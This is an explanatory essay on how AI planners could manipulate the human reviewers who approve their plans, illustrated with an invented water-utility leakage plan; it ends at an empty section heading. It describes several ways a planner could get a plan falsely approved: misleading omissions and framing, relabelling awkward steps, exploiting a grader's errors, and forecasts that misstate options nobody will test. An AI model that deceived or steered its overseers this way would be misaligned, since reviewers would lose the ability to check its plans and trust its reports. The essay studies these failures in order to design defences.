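# Manipulation of human reviewers by AI systems that propose plans with predicted outcomes

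## What plan review is and what counts as manipulation

In plan review, an AI system proposes a course of action and a human decides whether it goes ahead. The system lists the actions in order and predicts what each will do. The human reads the list, asks questions, and approves or refuses the plan. No action is taken before approval. Writers on AI safety have discussed plan review as a safeguard since at least 2011. Its value depends on the human's approval, which in turn depends on what the system shows them. A system that influenced the reviewer through its choice of plans or the wording of its predictions could get harmful plans approved, even if nobody intended this and the review looked sound from outside.

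In an invented example, a water utility loses a fifth of the water it pumps to leaks and asks an AI system for a plan to cut the loss. The system returns twelve steps. Step 1 is to put listening devices on the mains in the districts with the worst leaks. Step 5 is to lower the water pressure at night so that water escapes more slowly through cracks. Step 9 is to revise the utility's estimate of how much water unmetered households use. Each step comes with a prediction, such as "night-time losses in the hill district fall by 11% within three months, with no effect on customers". The utility's head of operations then approves the plan, questions it or rejects it.

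The twelve actions together are the *plan*, and each one is a *step*. A *forecast* is a stated prediction of what a step or the whole plan will cause. The AI system that submits the plan and its forecasts is the *proposer*, and the head of operations is the *reviewer*. The review exists to prevent *false approval*, which is approval of a plan the reviewer would reject if they understood it.

Step 9 could produce a false approval. A utility cannot measure all its leakage directly, so it estimates leakage by subtracting the water it can account for from the water it supplies. If it raises its estimate of household use, reported leakage falls even though the pipes leak as much as before. The forecast for the step, "reported leakage falls by three percentage points", would still be correct. A head of operations who approved step 9 as routine data cleaning, but would have removed it on seeing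 what it did, has given a false approval. Approving the step knowingly, because the lower figure is appealing, is bad management rather than a false approval, and plan review does not protect against it.

### The tool that shows its plan

The case for letting an AI system plan while people decide took shape in an exchange between Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the programmer Jaan Tallinn. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, were discussing the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky saw no reason why a very capable system would have to act at all. If it could calculate how the world would respond to different actions, its designers could have it report the answer and stop there. The model was Google Maps. The user states a goal, and the program returns instructions along with tools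 for picturing the intermediate and final outcomes. The user then adds a constraint or changes the goal, and the program changes its instructions. Karnofsky wrote the idea out as a few lines of code, which amount to this:

a* = the action a in A that gives the highest U(f(a, D))

Here A is the set of possible actions and D is a fixed body of data. The function f predicts the outcome of an action, and U scores that outcome against the user's goal. The last line of the program reports a*. An agent, meaning a system that acts by itself, could have the same code up to that line and then carry out a*. Tallinn found this difference less reassuring than Karnofsky did, partly because anyone could add a trivial second program that executed whatever the first one reported.

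Karnofsky made the argument publicly in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, and a reader reposted the relevant part in full as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky now called such a system a "tool". A tool calculates which action scores best, then summarises the calculation by listing that action, the intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and the other actions that scored well. Neither step requires the program to maximise anything by influencing the user. Google Maps has no reason to trick a driver into taking a particular road, and Karnofsky expected the same of a far more intelligent planner. It might misread a question and rank a bad option first, but he saw "no reason to expect intentional trickery or manipulation".

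Plan review provides safety because a person can reject a plan before it is carried out. *Tools versus agents*, a forum post on Karnofsky's distinction, imagines an AI system that is asked to prevent human suffering and finds two plans: kill all humans, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent would carry out the killing if it scored that plan higher, whereas a tool would print both plans, and any reader would know which to reject. The head of operations would just as easily catch a plan that stopped the leaks by shutting off the hill district.

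Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, responded the same year in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. One of his objections concerns the last line, the reporting step, which looks harmless. A full explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move is a search tree of billions of possible move sequences. When a planner recommends a DNA sequence because the resulting protein will cure cancer, people cannot verify for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted. (Biologists now have software that predicts folding, but a biologist who relies on it is trusting another program.) Yudkowsky supposed that after a dozen answers they had to take on faith, users would ask for plans they could understand.

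To meet the request for an explanation, the program has to model the user, predict what the user will believe after reading each possible explanation, and choose among the explanations by the result. The explanation is then an action that changes the user's beliefs. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is near and unavoidable, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and dies by suicide. The disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing, and the forecast was correct, so scoring explanations by the accuracy of their predictions does not prevent this outcome. If the program scores them by how good the final outcome is, a useful falsehood can score higher than the truth, and if it scores them by the user's happiness, it has reason to talk the user into taking drugs.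 Yudkowsky did not present any of these failures as certain, but argued that "just make suggestions" does not specify how the program chooses what to suggest.

Karnofsky is right about a program whose scoring doesn't depend on the reader's reaction, and Google Maps is close to this. But a driver can check a route by looking at it, while the head of operations cannot rerun a hydraulic model mentally. They have to rely heavily on the explanation, so whatever shapes the explanation also affects whether they approve the plan. *Task-directed AGI*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, lists as a subproblem how to have a system explain things to its programmers without making their reaction the quantity it maximises.

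Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, described another version of the idea in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). His "genie" carries out a command and then waits for the next one. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, the genie could also describe what it was going to do before doing it. Once it had permission, it would turn the valves itself instead of leaving the work to the utility's own crews, as a tool would. Either way, the reviewer still has to base the decision on a forecast that the proposer wrote.

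The same notes describe a problem that can arise without any deception. The consequences of a large plan are too many to list, so the genie has to summarise, and to summarise well it must know what its user would mind. If it has the user's values slightly wrong and does not know where, it may leave out the one detail that would have changed the decision. A preview helps when the system suspects that some feature of the outcome might bother the user but is unsure. A proposer that has no idea the utility cares about a dialysis clinic in the hill district, which draws water all night, will describe step 5 in good faith and leave out the clinic.

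### Manipulation, honest error and honest persuasion

A false approval therefore does not prove manipulation. *Manipulation* means influencing a reviewer's decision by bypassing or exploiting their judgement instead of informing it. The omitted clinic is an honest error, and so is a forecast of 11% based on an out-of-date map of the pipes. That figure misleads the reviewer, but its effect on the reviewer played no part in producing it. Honest persuasion does aim to affect the decision, but it works by informing the reviewer. Suppose the head of operations means to refuse step 5 for fear of complaints, and the proposer supplies pressure readings from a trial street where the top floors still had water. The head of operations may then approve the step, having learned something relevant to the question.

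*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) includes intent in its definition of deception, a concept related to manipulation: "intentionally misleading users or evaluators". The team, at Amazon, tests language models using two checklists for each scenario, one for the answer a user would see and one for the model's written reasoning. The second includes signs such as the model considering whether to deceive the user. Across eleven models, detection rates ranged from 14.45% to 72.72%. These rates cover seven kinds of risk, including deception, and the team designed the scenarios to elicit such behaviour, so they do not estimate how often a planner lies in ordinary use. They do suggest that this varies greatly between models. A head of operations reviewing a finished plan will often have only the visible answer to go on. Even the written reasoning is imperfect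 evidence because, as Kumarage and colleagues acknowledge, it does not always match what the model then does.

Defining manipulation by intent works for assigning blame but less well for designing a review, because it excludes true statements arranged to mislead and statements that mislead unintentionally. Reviewers need protection from both. The wider definition covers them, but some cases are hard to classify under it.

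A forecast can be manipulative because of what it omits, even if every sentence in it is true. For example, the forecast for a mains replacement might give the water saved but leave out the four months during which the high street will be closed. Every summary omits something, so omission alone doesn't make a forecast manipulative. If the proposer left out the closure because it misjudged how much the closure matters to the utility, it made a mistake. But if it did so because plans that mention roadworks get fewer approvals, it exploited the reviewer's trust that the summary is complete. The text is the same in both cases, so the reviewer can't tell from the forecast alone which one occurred.

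Framing is even harder to judge. "Saves four million litres a day" and "leaves four-fifths of the leakage in place" can describe the same plan, and no neutral wording exists. A photograph of a burst main outside a school both informs the reviewer about a risk and appeals to their fear. A warning that the contractor's price expires on Friday is useful if true, but it also reduces the time for reading. In such cases, it helps to ask whether the influence would persist if the reviewer found out how it worked. The readings from the trial street pass this test easily. A deadline that the proposer mentions because hurried reviewers approve more plans fails it, even if the deadline is real. Some cases remain unclear under this test, but a proposer that presents both framings side by side has done most of what anyone can reasonably ask.

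### Three sources of steering

The most familiar worry is that the proposer has aims of its own. Such a system treats approval as a means to something else and may state a forecast that differs from what it expects. If training had left the utility's planner preferring plans that put more valves under its control, it would have a motive to describe remote operation as a minor upgrade in step 4. Eli, a forum writer who sketched a planner that shows its users simulated outcomes, conceded that if the AI is working against the human there are "ample opportunities for deception and human-hacking". Karnofsky's argument addresses this source of manipulation, since a program without aims has no motive to trick anyone.

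Steering can also arise without such a motive. *Selection for approval* means choosing or training plans by how well reviewers rate them, which also favours plans that merely look good. Eli nearly built this into the sketch by accident. The design ranks plans by how much the human will like them, but Eli had almost typed that it ranks them by how likely the human is to approve, then realised that such a ranking could lead to deceiving the human. The two rankings agree on most plans but differ on the ones that matter, such as a plan whose step 9 reads as tidy bookkeeping. On Arbital, Yudkowsky raised a similar worry with Paul Christiano, a researcher who had proposed AI systems guided by predicted human approval. Yudkowsky argued that a strong enough search would find a case in which people approve something extreme by mistake. Christiano expected most mispredictions of human wishes to do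 little harm. But he granted that something may go wrong if a system optimises its plans to escape the label "objectionable", and thought that no design should ever do so. They disagreed about whether a design can prevent this kind of optimisation.

The remaining source is the forecast itself, because forecasts change what people do. If the utility announces that the hill district will probably run short of water in August, residents fill their baths and tanks in July, and the district runs short. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay argued that an AI system that seeks to be right, and can predict the effects of its own announcements, may come to favour self-fulfilling forecasts. This can happen even if the system's plans are good and its statements are true.

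These sources require different precautions, and a single false approval is seldom enough to identify which one caused it. If the head of operations had approved step 9, the cause might have been a scheming planner, a ranking that rewarded bland descriptions, or a mistake about what the utility meant by leakage. Proof that the planner has no hidden aims would rule out only the first of these.

### One more round

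Many plans go through *iterated review*, in which the proposer answers questions, revises the plan and resubmits it over several rounds, much as Karnofsky's user adds a constraint and asks the program again. In the debate on Arbital, Christiano argued that involving a human in every medium- or long-term decision would soon become impractical, and described a system that would usually predict its user's response and only occasionally ask for it. Yudkowsky (2015) replied with the case of an important remark that a person would make at least once in a hundred rounds. The best prediction for any single round is that the person won't make it, but leaving it out of all hundred would be catastrophic. Extra rounds with a real person give the reviewer a chance to raise such rare but decisive objections. Yet Yudkowsky also expected the checks that people miss to be correlated, so checking a plan from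 ten angles may protect less than ten independent checks would.

The proposer also gains from repeated rounds of review. Suppose the head of operations sends the plan back and asks why step 9 raises the estimate of household use. The next version may drop the step, or it may keep the step under the heading "improving data quality" and move the awkward figure to an appendix. A proposer that revises in response to objections can arrive at either version, since both remove the objection. Bostrom advised against asking too many questions of a system one does not trust, because its answers give it chances to manipulate the reader psychologically. For previews of an AI's plans, he leaned towards a simple veto that could be used only a few times, rather than a power to adjust every detail. A careful manager's instinct, however, is to keep asking until the plan looks right. Another round of review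 may add protection, or it may give the proposer another chance to steer the reviewer.

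## Generating and choosing the plans that reach the reviewer

The plan that enters the first round of review has usually been chosen over others. An AI planner can write a hundred versions of the utility's leakage plan in less time than an engineer needs to write one, but the head of operations will read only one of them, or perhaps three, so the utility needs a way to discard the rest. An obvious method is to have a program predict how the head of operations would rate each version, then submit the one with the highest predicted rating. This is the simplest form of selection for approval, and it makes a false approval more likely even if the planner has no aims of its own.

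### How picking the best plan picks up errors

Ratings are never exactly right. Any rating R can be split into two parts:

R = V + E

Here V is the plan's true value to the utility and E is the reviewer's error, which is positive when the reviewer overrates the plan. A plan can rank first out of a hundred because V is large or because E is large, and the ranking doesn't show which. Searching for the highest R therefore also favours the plans that the reviewer most overrates. The chosen plan then tends to turn out worse than its rating, which decision theorists call the optimiser's curse.

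A simple model shows how big the effect can be. Suppose V follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An average plan then has value 0, and a plan with value 2 is better than about 98% of the others. Suppose E also follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and does not depend on V. This reviewer makes mistakes but has no bias for or against plans in general. Ratings then have a standard deviation of √(1 + s²). If the planner writes n plans and submits the one with the highest rating, the expected rating of that plan is

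m√(1 + s²)

where m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Only part of this rating reflects real quality. True value accounts for a share 1/(1 + s²) of the variation in ratings, and in this model a plan with rating R has an expected true value of R/(1 + s²). The expected true value of the winning plan is therefore

m√(1 + s²) / (1 + s²) = m/√(1 + s²)

With n = 100 and s = 3, the reviewer's errors are typically three times as large as the real differences between plans, and m is about 2.5. The winner has an expected rating of about 7.9, of which about 0.8 is true value and 7.1 is error. It is still better than an average plan in expectation, but about one time in five it will be worse. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of plans.

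| Plans compared | Expected rating of the winner | Expected true value | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 10.3 | 1.0 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 12.2 | 1.2 | 11.0 |

Extra search does help in this model, but slowly. Going from 10 candidates to 10,000 adds about 0.7 to the chosen plan's true value and 7.3 to its rating. The harm comes from the head of operations overestimating the plan. If they approve anything they rate above 5, only about 6% of individual plans pass, but the highest-rated of 100 plans passes more than 99% of the time. Its expected true value is only 0.8, so the standard no longer screens out much.

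### When a few errors are enormous

The bell curve makes huge errors extremely rare, but a real reviewer may judge most plans quite well and a few very badly. Step 9 of the leakage plan, which raises the estimate of household water use, is a small example. A more extreme plan could remove most of the reported leakage through such revisions without repairing any pipes.

Suppose the head of operations rates every plan correctly except the one in 1,000 that contains an accounting change of this kind, which they overrate by 20 points. The chance that a search includes such a plan is 1% with 10 candidates, about 10% with 100, and about 63% with 1,000. Whenever a search includes one, such a plan gets the highest rating and is chosen. The expected true value of the chosen plan is about 2.3 with 100 candidates but about 1.4 with 1,000, so the larger search produces a worse plan on average.

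*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result of this kind for errors with a *heavy tail*, meaning that the chance of an error above a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the size grows. The proof assumes that the error is independent of true value and has a much heavier tail. If one keeps only plans rated above some threshold and raises the threshold without limit, the expected true value of the remaining plans falls back to that of an average plan. This happens because a sufficiently extreme rating is almost always the result of one extreme error, so it gives almost no information about the plan's quality. With light enough tails, expected true value instead keeps rising with the threshold, provided that true value has no upper limit.

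It is hard to know which case describes a human reviewer. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of sample texts with two reward models, which are programs that predict how people would rate a text. The ratings mostly had bell-shaped distributions, with one ambiguous result. This is mildly reassuring, but they could search only a tiny part of the possible texts, and they thought the assumption that errors are independent of quality probably fails in practice. Without independence, light tails are not enough to ensure that the highest-rated plans are good. In one of their examples, the reviewer has no bias at any level of quality but makes errors only on middling plans. The very highest ratings then go almost entirely to middling plans, however many plans compete. Something similar could happen at the utility if the head of operations can easily judge excellent and terrible plans but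 finds elaborate mediocre ones confusing.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that for any measure of true value, and however closely a rating is required to match it, some rating meets the requirement and still leads to catastrophe when a system optimises it. The proof takes an accurate rating and adds a spike at the worst possible outcome, so that this outcome scores highest. The spike is so narrow that a spot check would almost certainly miss it, but a strong enough search will find it. The theorem shows that such ratings exist, not that they are common. It does not imply that a particular head of operations has such a spike in their judgement, but it does mean that a good record on ordinary plans cannot rule one out.

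### Systems that aim at approval

In the model above, the planner writes plans without regard to the reviewer's mistakes, and the ranking finds those mistakes by chance. A planner that can predict the reviewer could look for them directly. A dispute about a design by Paul Christiano centres on this possibility. Christiano's exchange with Yudkowsky on Arbital concerned the same idea.

Christiano set out the design in *Approval directed agents*, using an AI system called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because the rating is hypothetical, Hugh does not have to rate anything in practice, and Arthur can suppose that Hugh had hours to think, along with assistants and powerful computers. The less able of the two limits the quality of the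 decisions, because Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both.

In return, Christiano expected such a system to fail gently. If Hugh were apathetic and judged actions superficially, Arthur would behave half-heartedly, whereas a system with a badly specified goal might work against its users and hide the fact. Christiano also recognised that Hugh might give a high rating to an action he does not understand, and that a system maximising his approval might find and take that action. As a remedy, Christiano suggested making Arthur's internal steps approval-directed too. Arthur would then never begin a search for Hugh's mistakes, because Hugh would not approve of it.

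In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against this whole family of designs in a series of essays, one of them written with Garrett Baker. He criticized any system in which an *actor* proposes plans, a *grader* rates them, and the actor's only aim is a high grade. Suppose the designers want diamonds and succeed completely in building such an actor, with a grader that estimates how many diamonds each plan will produce. Even then, the actor aims for high estimates, and producing diamonds is only one way to get them.

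The grader makes mistakes. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so some will receive enormous grades because of a flaw in the grader's reasoning. These plans outscore honest ones, whose grades are limited by the number of diamonds they can deliver. A more capable actor is better at finding plans that exploit flaws, and it has a strong incentive to submit them. A better grader makes them harder to find but doesn't remove that incentive. Turner was about 95% confident that developers will not train a grader that is secure against an actor of comparable intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor.

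Turner illustrated the argument with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard or about her judgement that he is working hard. At first, he would behave well in either case. But the boy who cares about her judgement notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and thinks better of any plan that involves the gym, so he studies a little less and spends more time there. If he became far more intelligent, he would find an argument that earns her highest praise without doing any schoolwork. The boy who cares about working hard has no reason to look for such an argument.

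The argument concerns what the finished system aims at, so it does not count against using human ratings during training. It also does not cover a person who thinks of a few plans and picks the one that feels best, because their goal in life is not to find the plan that feels best. Turner did think that it rules out approval-directed agents with a rich set of possible actions. A single action gives less scope for trickery than a whole plan, but Turner expected a clever system to find serious exploits even if each action were only a three-paragraph description in English, which is about the length of a step in the leakage plan together with its forecast.

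Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, accepted the danger but not the conclusion. Nearly every proposal that Shah considered promising relies on people for information about what is good, and errors can enter as that information is passed to the system. A mother who wants her son to value hard work might instead get one who values difficult tasks, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, a trainer who mistakes a picture of diamonds for real ones, and rewards the system for it, may produce a system that values pictures of diamonds. That system would not need to trick a grader, but it would pursue the wrong thing just as capably. Shah wanted this risk compared with the risk of a tricked grader. He also thought that an imperfect grader could be adequate, as long as the actor it faces cannot exploit its errors. He was not reassured by a system considering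 only two or three plans, since its safety then depends on how it came up with them.

Turner replied that the two designs need different degrees of accuracy. If one student cares slightly more about grades and another slightly more about learning, both will probably do well at school. Their values guide their thinking, and neither searches for the thought that would most strongly trigger those values. A system that values diamonds would likewise try not to fool itself, because doing so would produce fewer diamonds. A grader, by contrast, has to be right about the highest-rated plan the actor can find, and one large overestimate is enough to ruin the result. Shah answered that wrong values would direct the system's search just as strongly as right ones. He added that trainers can instil the right values only if they can already judge the system's plans accurately, in which case they also have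 a robust grader. Shah ended up unsure which design is better. Another participant still preferred systems with their own values but agreed that the answer was not obvious.

Turner's point about incentives applies to the utility whether Turner or Shah is right about the long run. If the planner's aim is to get the head of operations' approval, training the head of operations to read plans more carefully makes approval harder to get but doesn't change the aim. But Shah's reply means that the utility cannot solve the problem by buying a planner that "really cares" about leaks, because the people who trained it had to judge its plans and may have been fooled by the same tidy bookkeeping. The utility can more easily control whether the search has access to a prediction of the head of operations' rating.

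*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* is a more recent defence of Christiano's idea, and its argument depends on when the judgement takes place. A system that maximises a person's future approval has a reason to manipulate that person. If the system instead judges plans by what the person, as they are now, would think of them, a plan to deceive them next month scores badly, because they would object on learning of it. The post compares this to someone who admires an honest friend and would be ashamed to win the friend's praise by a trick. It leaves two problems open. The system would need more judgements than a human could supply, so it must use a learned imitation of the person, which may diverge from the real one. The imitation also knows no more than the person does, and cannot judge an idea that the person has never met. This approach would help against a plan that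 works by changing the head of operations' mind later, but not with step 9, which they misread today.

### Drawing from the good plans instead of taking the best

Another way to reduce the danger is to search less hard. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this to work. In its model, a sufficiently capable system that maximises an imperfect objective causes a catastrophe unless the objective contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. But for any amount of information, some imperfect objective lets a sufficiently constrained system do better than the status quo. The constraint keeps the system's choices close to a random choice from a starting set.

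Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), had already proposed a precise way to limit a search. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the method starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them. The system ranks these by expected value, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random. Taylor called this *quantilization*. The utility could collect 1,000 leakage plans of the kind its engineers normally write, keep the ten with the highest ratings, and pick one at random.

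The safety guarantee takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose a fraction b of ordinary plans is disastrous. In the worst case the reviewer overrates all of these, and every one of them lands in the top fraction q. They then make up b/q of the plans that remain, so the chance of drawing one is at most b/q. If one ordinary plan in a million is disastrous and q = 0.01, the chance is at most

0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001

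or one in 10,000. The bound holds however badly the reviewer misjudges the disastrous plans. It also covers costs of any size. According to MIRI, the expected cost of choosing from the top 10% is at most ten times the expected cost of an ordinary action, and for the top 1% it is at most a hundred times. Taylor showed that quantilization is the best strategy among those that limit costs in this way.

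Taking the best of 100 ordinary plans satisfies the same bound, because a disastrous plan can be chosen only if it is among the 100, and the chance of that is at most 100 times the base rate. Choosing the best of a small number of ordinary plans is therefore not much riskier than quantilization. The protection disappears when the number of candidates grows without limit, or when the planner tailors plans to the rating so that they are no longer ordinary. In the example with one misleading accounting plan in 1,000, quantilization with q = 0.01 selects such a plan 10% of the time, while taking the best of 1,000 does so 63% of the time. A 10% risk is still high, and it depends heavily on the base rate.

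Limiting the search lowers the expected true value of the chosen plan. In the bell-curve model with s = 3, a random plan from the top 1% has an expected true value of about 0.84, compared with about 1.54 for the best of a million plans. *Explained simply quantilizers*, a forum post, points out that users can adjust the fraction q to suit their tolerance for risk. Raising q to 0.1 reduces the worst-case chance of disaster in the example to one in 100,000, but it also reduces the expected true value to about 0.55. Because quantilization draws from ordinary plans, it also misses brilliant ones that no engineer would normally write.

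The guarantee depends on the assumed rate of disasters among "ordinary" plans. Nobody at the utility could confirm a rate of one per million without examining millions of plans. If the real rate is one in 200, the bound for q = 0.01 allows a disaster half the time. The rate also depends on who writes the ordinary plans. If the planner writes them, its training determines what counts as ordinary. Plans from the utility's archive have a known history, but there may be only a few dozen of them. Turner asked whether a suitable cut-off exists if the starting distribution covers every possible plan equally, since nearly all of those plans would achieve nothing.

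*When to use quantilization* makes explicit the original theory's further assumption that whatever the rating leaves out can only make a plan worse. The post justifies relying on human examples by supposing that people may forget to mention some possible failures but should not overlook the mistakes they often make themselves. This may not hold for the utility. If its engineers routinely forget the dialysis clinic when they lower the night-time pressure, most plans in the top 1% will also fail to account for it.

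The bound also covers only a single choice. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. In the leakage plan, if the planner chooses each of the twelve steps separately from the top 1% of options for that step, a particular combination can become up to 100¹² times as likely as it was among ordinary plans. A harmful combination that no engineer would have put together could then become fairly likely. The utility should therefore draw whole plans rather than individual steps. Even then, a hundred separate draws, each with a risk of one in 10,000, could carry a total risk of nearly 1%.

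### Choices for the utility

In the bell-curve model, the utility gains far more from better ratings than from extra candidate plans. A reviewer with s = 1 who chooses from ten plans gets an expected true value of about 1.1, slightly more than a reviewer with s = 3 gets from 1,000. Money spent on checking a few plans in the field, for example by measuring the pressure on a trial street, may therefore achieve more than another night of computing. The head of operations could also use past results to discount the ratings. In the model, the right discount for s = 3 is to divide by ten. But this correction depends on a good estimate of s, and it fails for the rare, enormous errors that do the most damage.

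Kwa and colleagues point out that limiting the rating scale prevents the failure that heavy tails cause, because no error can then raise a plan's rating arbitrarily far. But limits can hide real differences. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing. If Hugh gives the best action a score of 1 and everything else a score of 0, Arthur drives across, because crossing is 99% likely to be the best action. To prevent this, Hugh has to score a collapse far below a needless detour. A scale with a ceiling but no floor would allow that and still prevent the heavy-tail failure, though some bad plans might tie with the good ones at the top.

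The choice of who ranks the plans affects how accurately the reviewer judges the winner. If the ranking uses a prediction of the head of operations' rating, the winning plan is one that they are likely to overrate, and their review adds little because the plan was already selected for a high predicted rating. If an engineer ranks the plans instead, and makes errors of the same size that are unrelated to those of the head of operations, the best of 100 plans still has a true value of about 0.8, but the head of operations will now rate it at about 0.8 on average instead of 7.9, and can refuse it. This works only if the two people make different mistakes, and an engineer who trained in the same department may also regard step 9 as routine.

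The head of operations would also learn from seeing rejected plans. In the bell-curve model with 100 candidates, the runner-up's expected rating is only about one point below the winner's. A winner rated 15 points above the rest may be brilliant, but it may also contain something that the rating badly misjudges, and comparing it with the runner-up could show which step makes the difference. Karnofsky's tool was meant to list other high-scoring options for its user. The utility should itself draw part of this list at random from the rejected plans, because a planner that picks the alternatives can choose weak ones to make its favourite look better. If the head of operations keeps asking for new draws until a plan appeals to them, that plan has again been selected for its appeal.

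## Getting honest forecasts for each step

Comparing the winning plan with a rejected one only helps if the forecasts for both are honest. One way to encourage honesty is to reward forecasters for accuracy using a *scoring rule*, a formula that sets the reward based on the forecast and the actual result. Scoring rules work well for the weather, which forecasts don't affect, but less well for plans, because the head of operations uses the forecasts to decide which steps go ahead. The forecasts therefore affect which results can be observed.

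### How a scoring rule rewards honesty

The best-known scoring rule comes from a 1950 article on weather forecasting by Glenn Brier, and it penalises the squared error. Suppose the proposer gives a repair scheme a probability p of success. The penalty is

(p − x)²

where x is 1 if the scheme succeeds and 0 if it fails. A forecast of 0.8 costs 0.04 after a success and 0.64 after a failure. If the proposer believes that the true chance of success is q, its expected penalty is

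q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is zero when the proposer reports what it believes and positive otherwise, so honesty gives the lowest expected penalty. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if the honest report always has a better expected score than any other report. The log score, which is also strictly proper, uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers already use the log score to train language models to predict text.

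The other term, q(1 − q), is the penalty that even an honest forecaster expects, because the event is uncertain. It is 0.25 for an even chance, 0.09 for a chance of one in ten, and zero for a certainty. Unlike a weather forecaster, a proposer can reduce this term by steering the utility towards schemes whose results are easy to predict.

### Forecasts that nobody tests

Suppose the utility can afford only one of two repair schemes. Scheme A would succeed with probability 0.5 and scheme B with probability 0.1. Only the proposer knows these probabilities, and the utility carries out whichever scheme has the higher forecast. If the proposer is honest, the utility chooses A and the expected penalty is 0.25. If the proposer reports 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B, the utility chooses B and the expected penalty is 0.09.

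The proposer lied only about A, and nobody discovers the lie because nobody carries out A. Its forecast for B is exactly right. An auditor who compared forecasts with results over many such decisions would find that schemes given a 10% chance of success succeeded about 10% of the time, and would probably call the proposer reliable.

The computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that the problem is general. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes their result as applying to scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, so that correctly predicting a failure earns as much as correctly predicting a success. If the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no such rule can guarantee that a single forecaster will lead them to the action they would most prefer.

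Consulting several forecasters does not automatically help. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind power. Experts revise a public forecast in turn, and each earns the amount by which they improve its score. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports this, the company invests in wind, and the expert earns nothing because they did not change the wind forecast. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, which the expert believes is worse, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

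### Giving every option some chance

Chen and colleagues proved that a market of this kind can make honest forecasting the best strategy only if every action has some chance of being chosen. The decision maker then divides the score by the probability that the chosen action had of being selected. There are rare exceptions when there is only one forecaster.

The utility could carry out the scheme with the higher forecast nine times in ten and the other scheme one time in ten. It would divide the penalty by 0.9 in the first case and by 0.1 in the second. Each scheme then adds its full expected penalty to the total, because the penalty is larger when the scheme is less likely to be tested. Honest forecasts give an expected total penalty of 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. Reporting A as 0.05 raises the expected penalty for A to 0.4525 and the total to 0.5425, so the forecaster no longer gains by lying. Chen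 and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. If the assistant picks the question at random and weights the mark accordingly, students have no reason to neglect any question.

The drawback is that the utility must sometimes carry out the worse scheme on purpose. It can make this as rare as it likes, but a scheme with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being carried out needs a penalty 1,000 times as large, and training a model on such rare results takes a lot of data. Hudson adds that people often cannot commit to a sufficiently bad action, however low its probability. For example, no head of operations would agree to cut off the hill district occasionally to keep a forecaster honest.

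A long plan makes this harder. If the head of operations can accept or strike out each of twelve steps, the plan has 2¹² = 4,096 possible versions. If 5% of decisions were set aside for a version picked at random, each version would have about a one in 82,000 chance of being picked that way. Randomising makes more sense for a single step on a small scale. The utility could try schemes A and B on a few randomly chosen streets and score the forecasts for those streets.

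### Paying the forecaster in shares

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, avoid randomising. Their forecaster recommends one action, the decision maker follows the recommendation, and the forecaster receives a share of the result. In a simple version, a successful repair is worth 1 and a failed one is worth 0. The proposer forecasts an average value of m for its recommended scheme and thereby buys m shares, each of which pays out the value of the result. The price rises as it buys more, so that m shares cost m²/2 in total. If the true chance of success is q, the expected profit is

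mq − m²/2

This is highest when m = q, where it equals q²/2. The proposer can therefore expect 0.125 from recommending A and 0.005 from recommending B, so it does best by recommending A with an honest forecast of 0.5.

The method works because the forecaster's reward rises with the value of the result. This also limits what the decision maker can reward. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that a rule that never rewards a bad recommendation can give the forecaster a positive reason to be honest about the best action and its expected value, but not about anything else that might follow from the action. Suppose the best action has ten equally likely outcomes and a poor action is certain to lead to one bad outcome. A squared-error score for the full list of probabilities would give an average of 0.1 for honestly recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the poor one, so the forecaster would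 again do better by recommending an action that fails predictably.

Hudson objects that this approach requires the decision maker to put a value on every outcome, and that it can fail if the outcome changes their values or their ability to report them honestly. The utility would not have to write down all its values beforehand, since it could judge the result afterward, but it would still need a trustworthy measure of that result. If it rewarded lower reported leakage, step 9 of the plan, which raises the estimate of household use, could earn the same reward as repairing a main.

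### When the proposer wants approval

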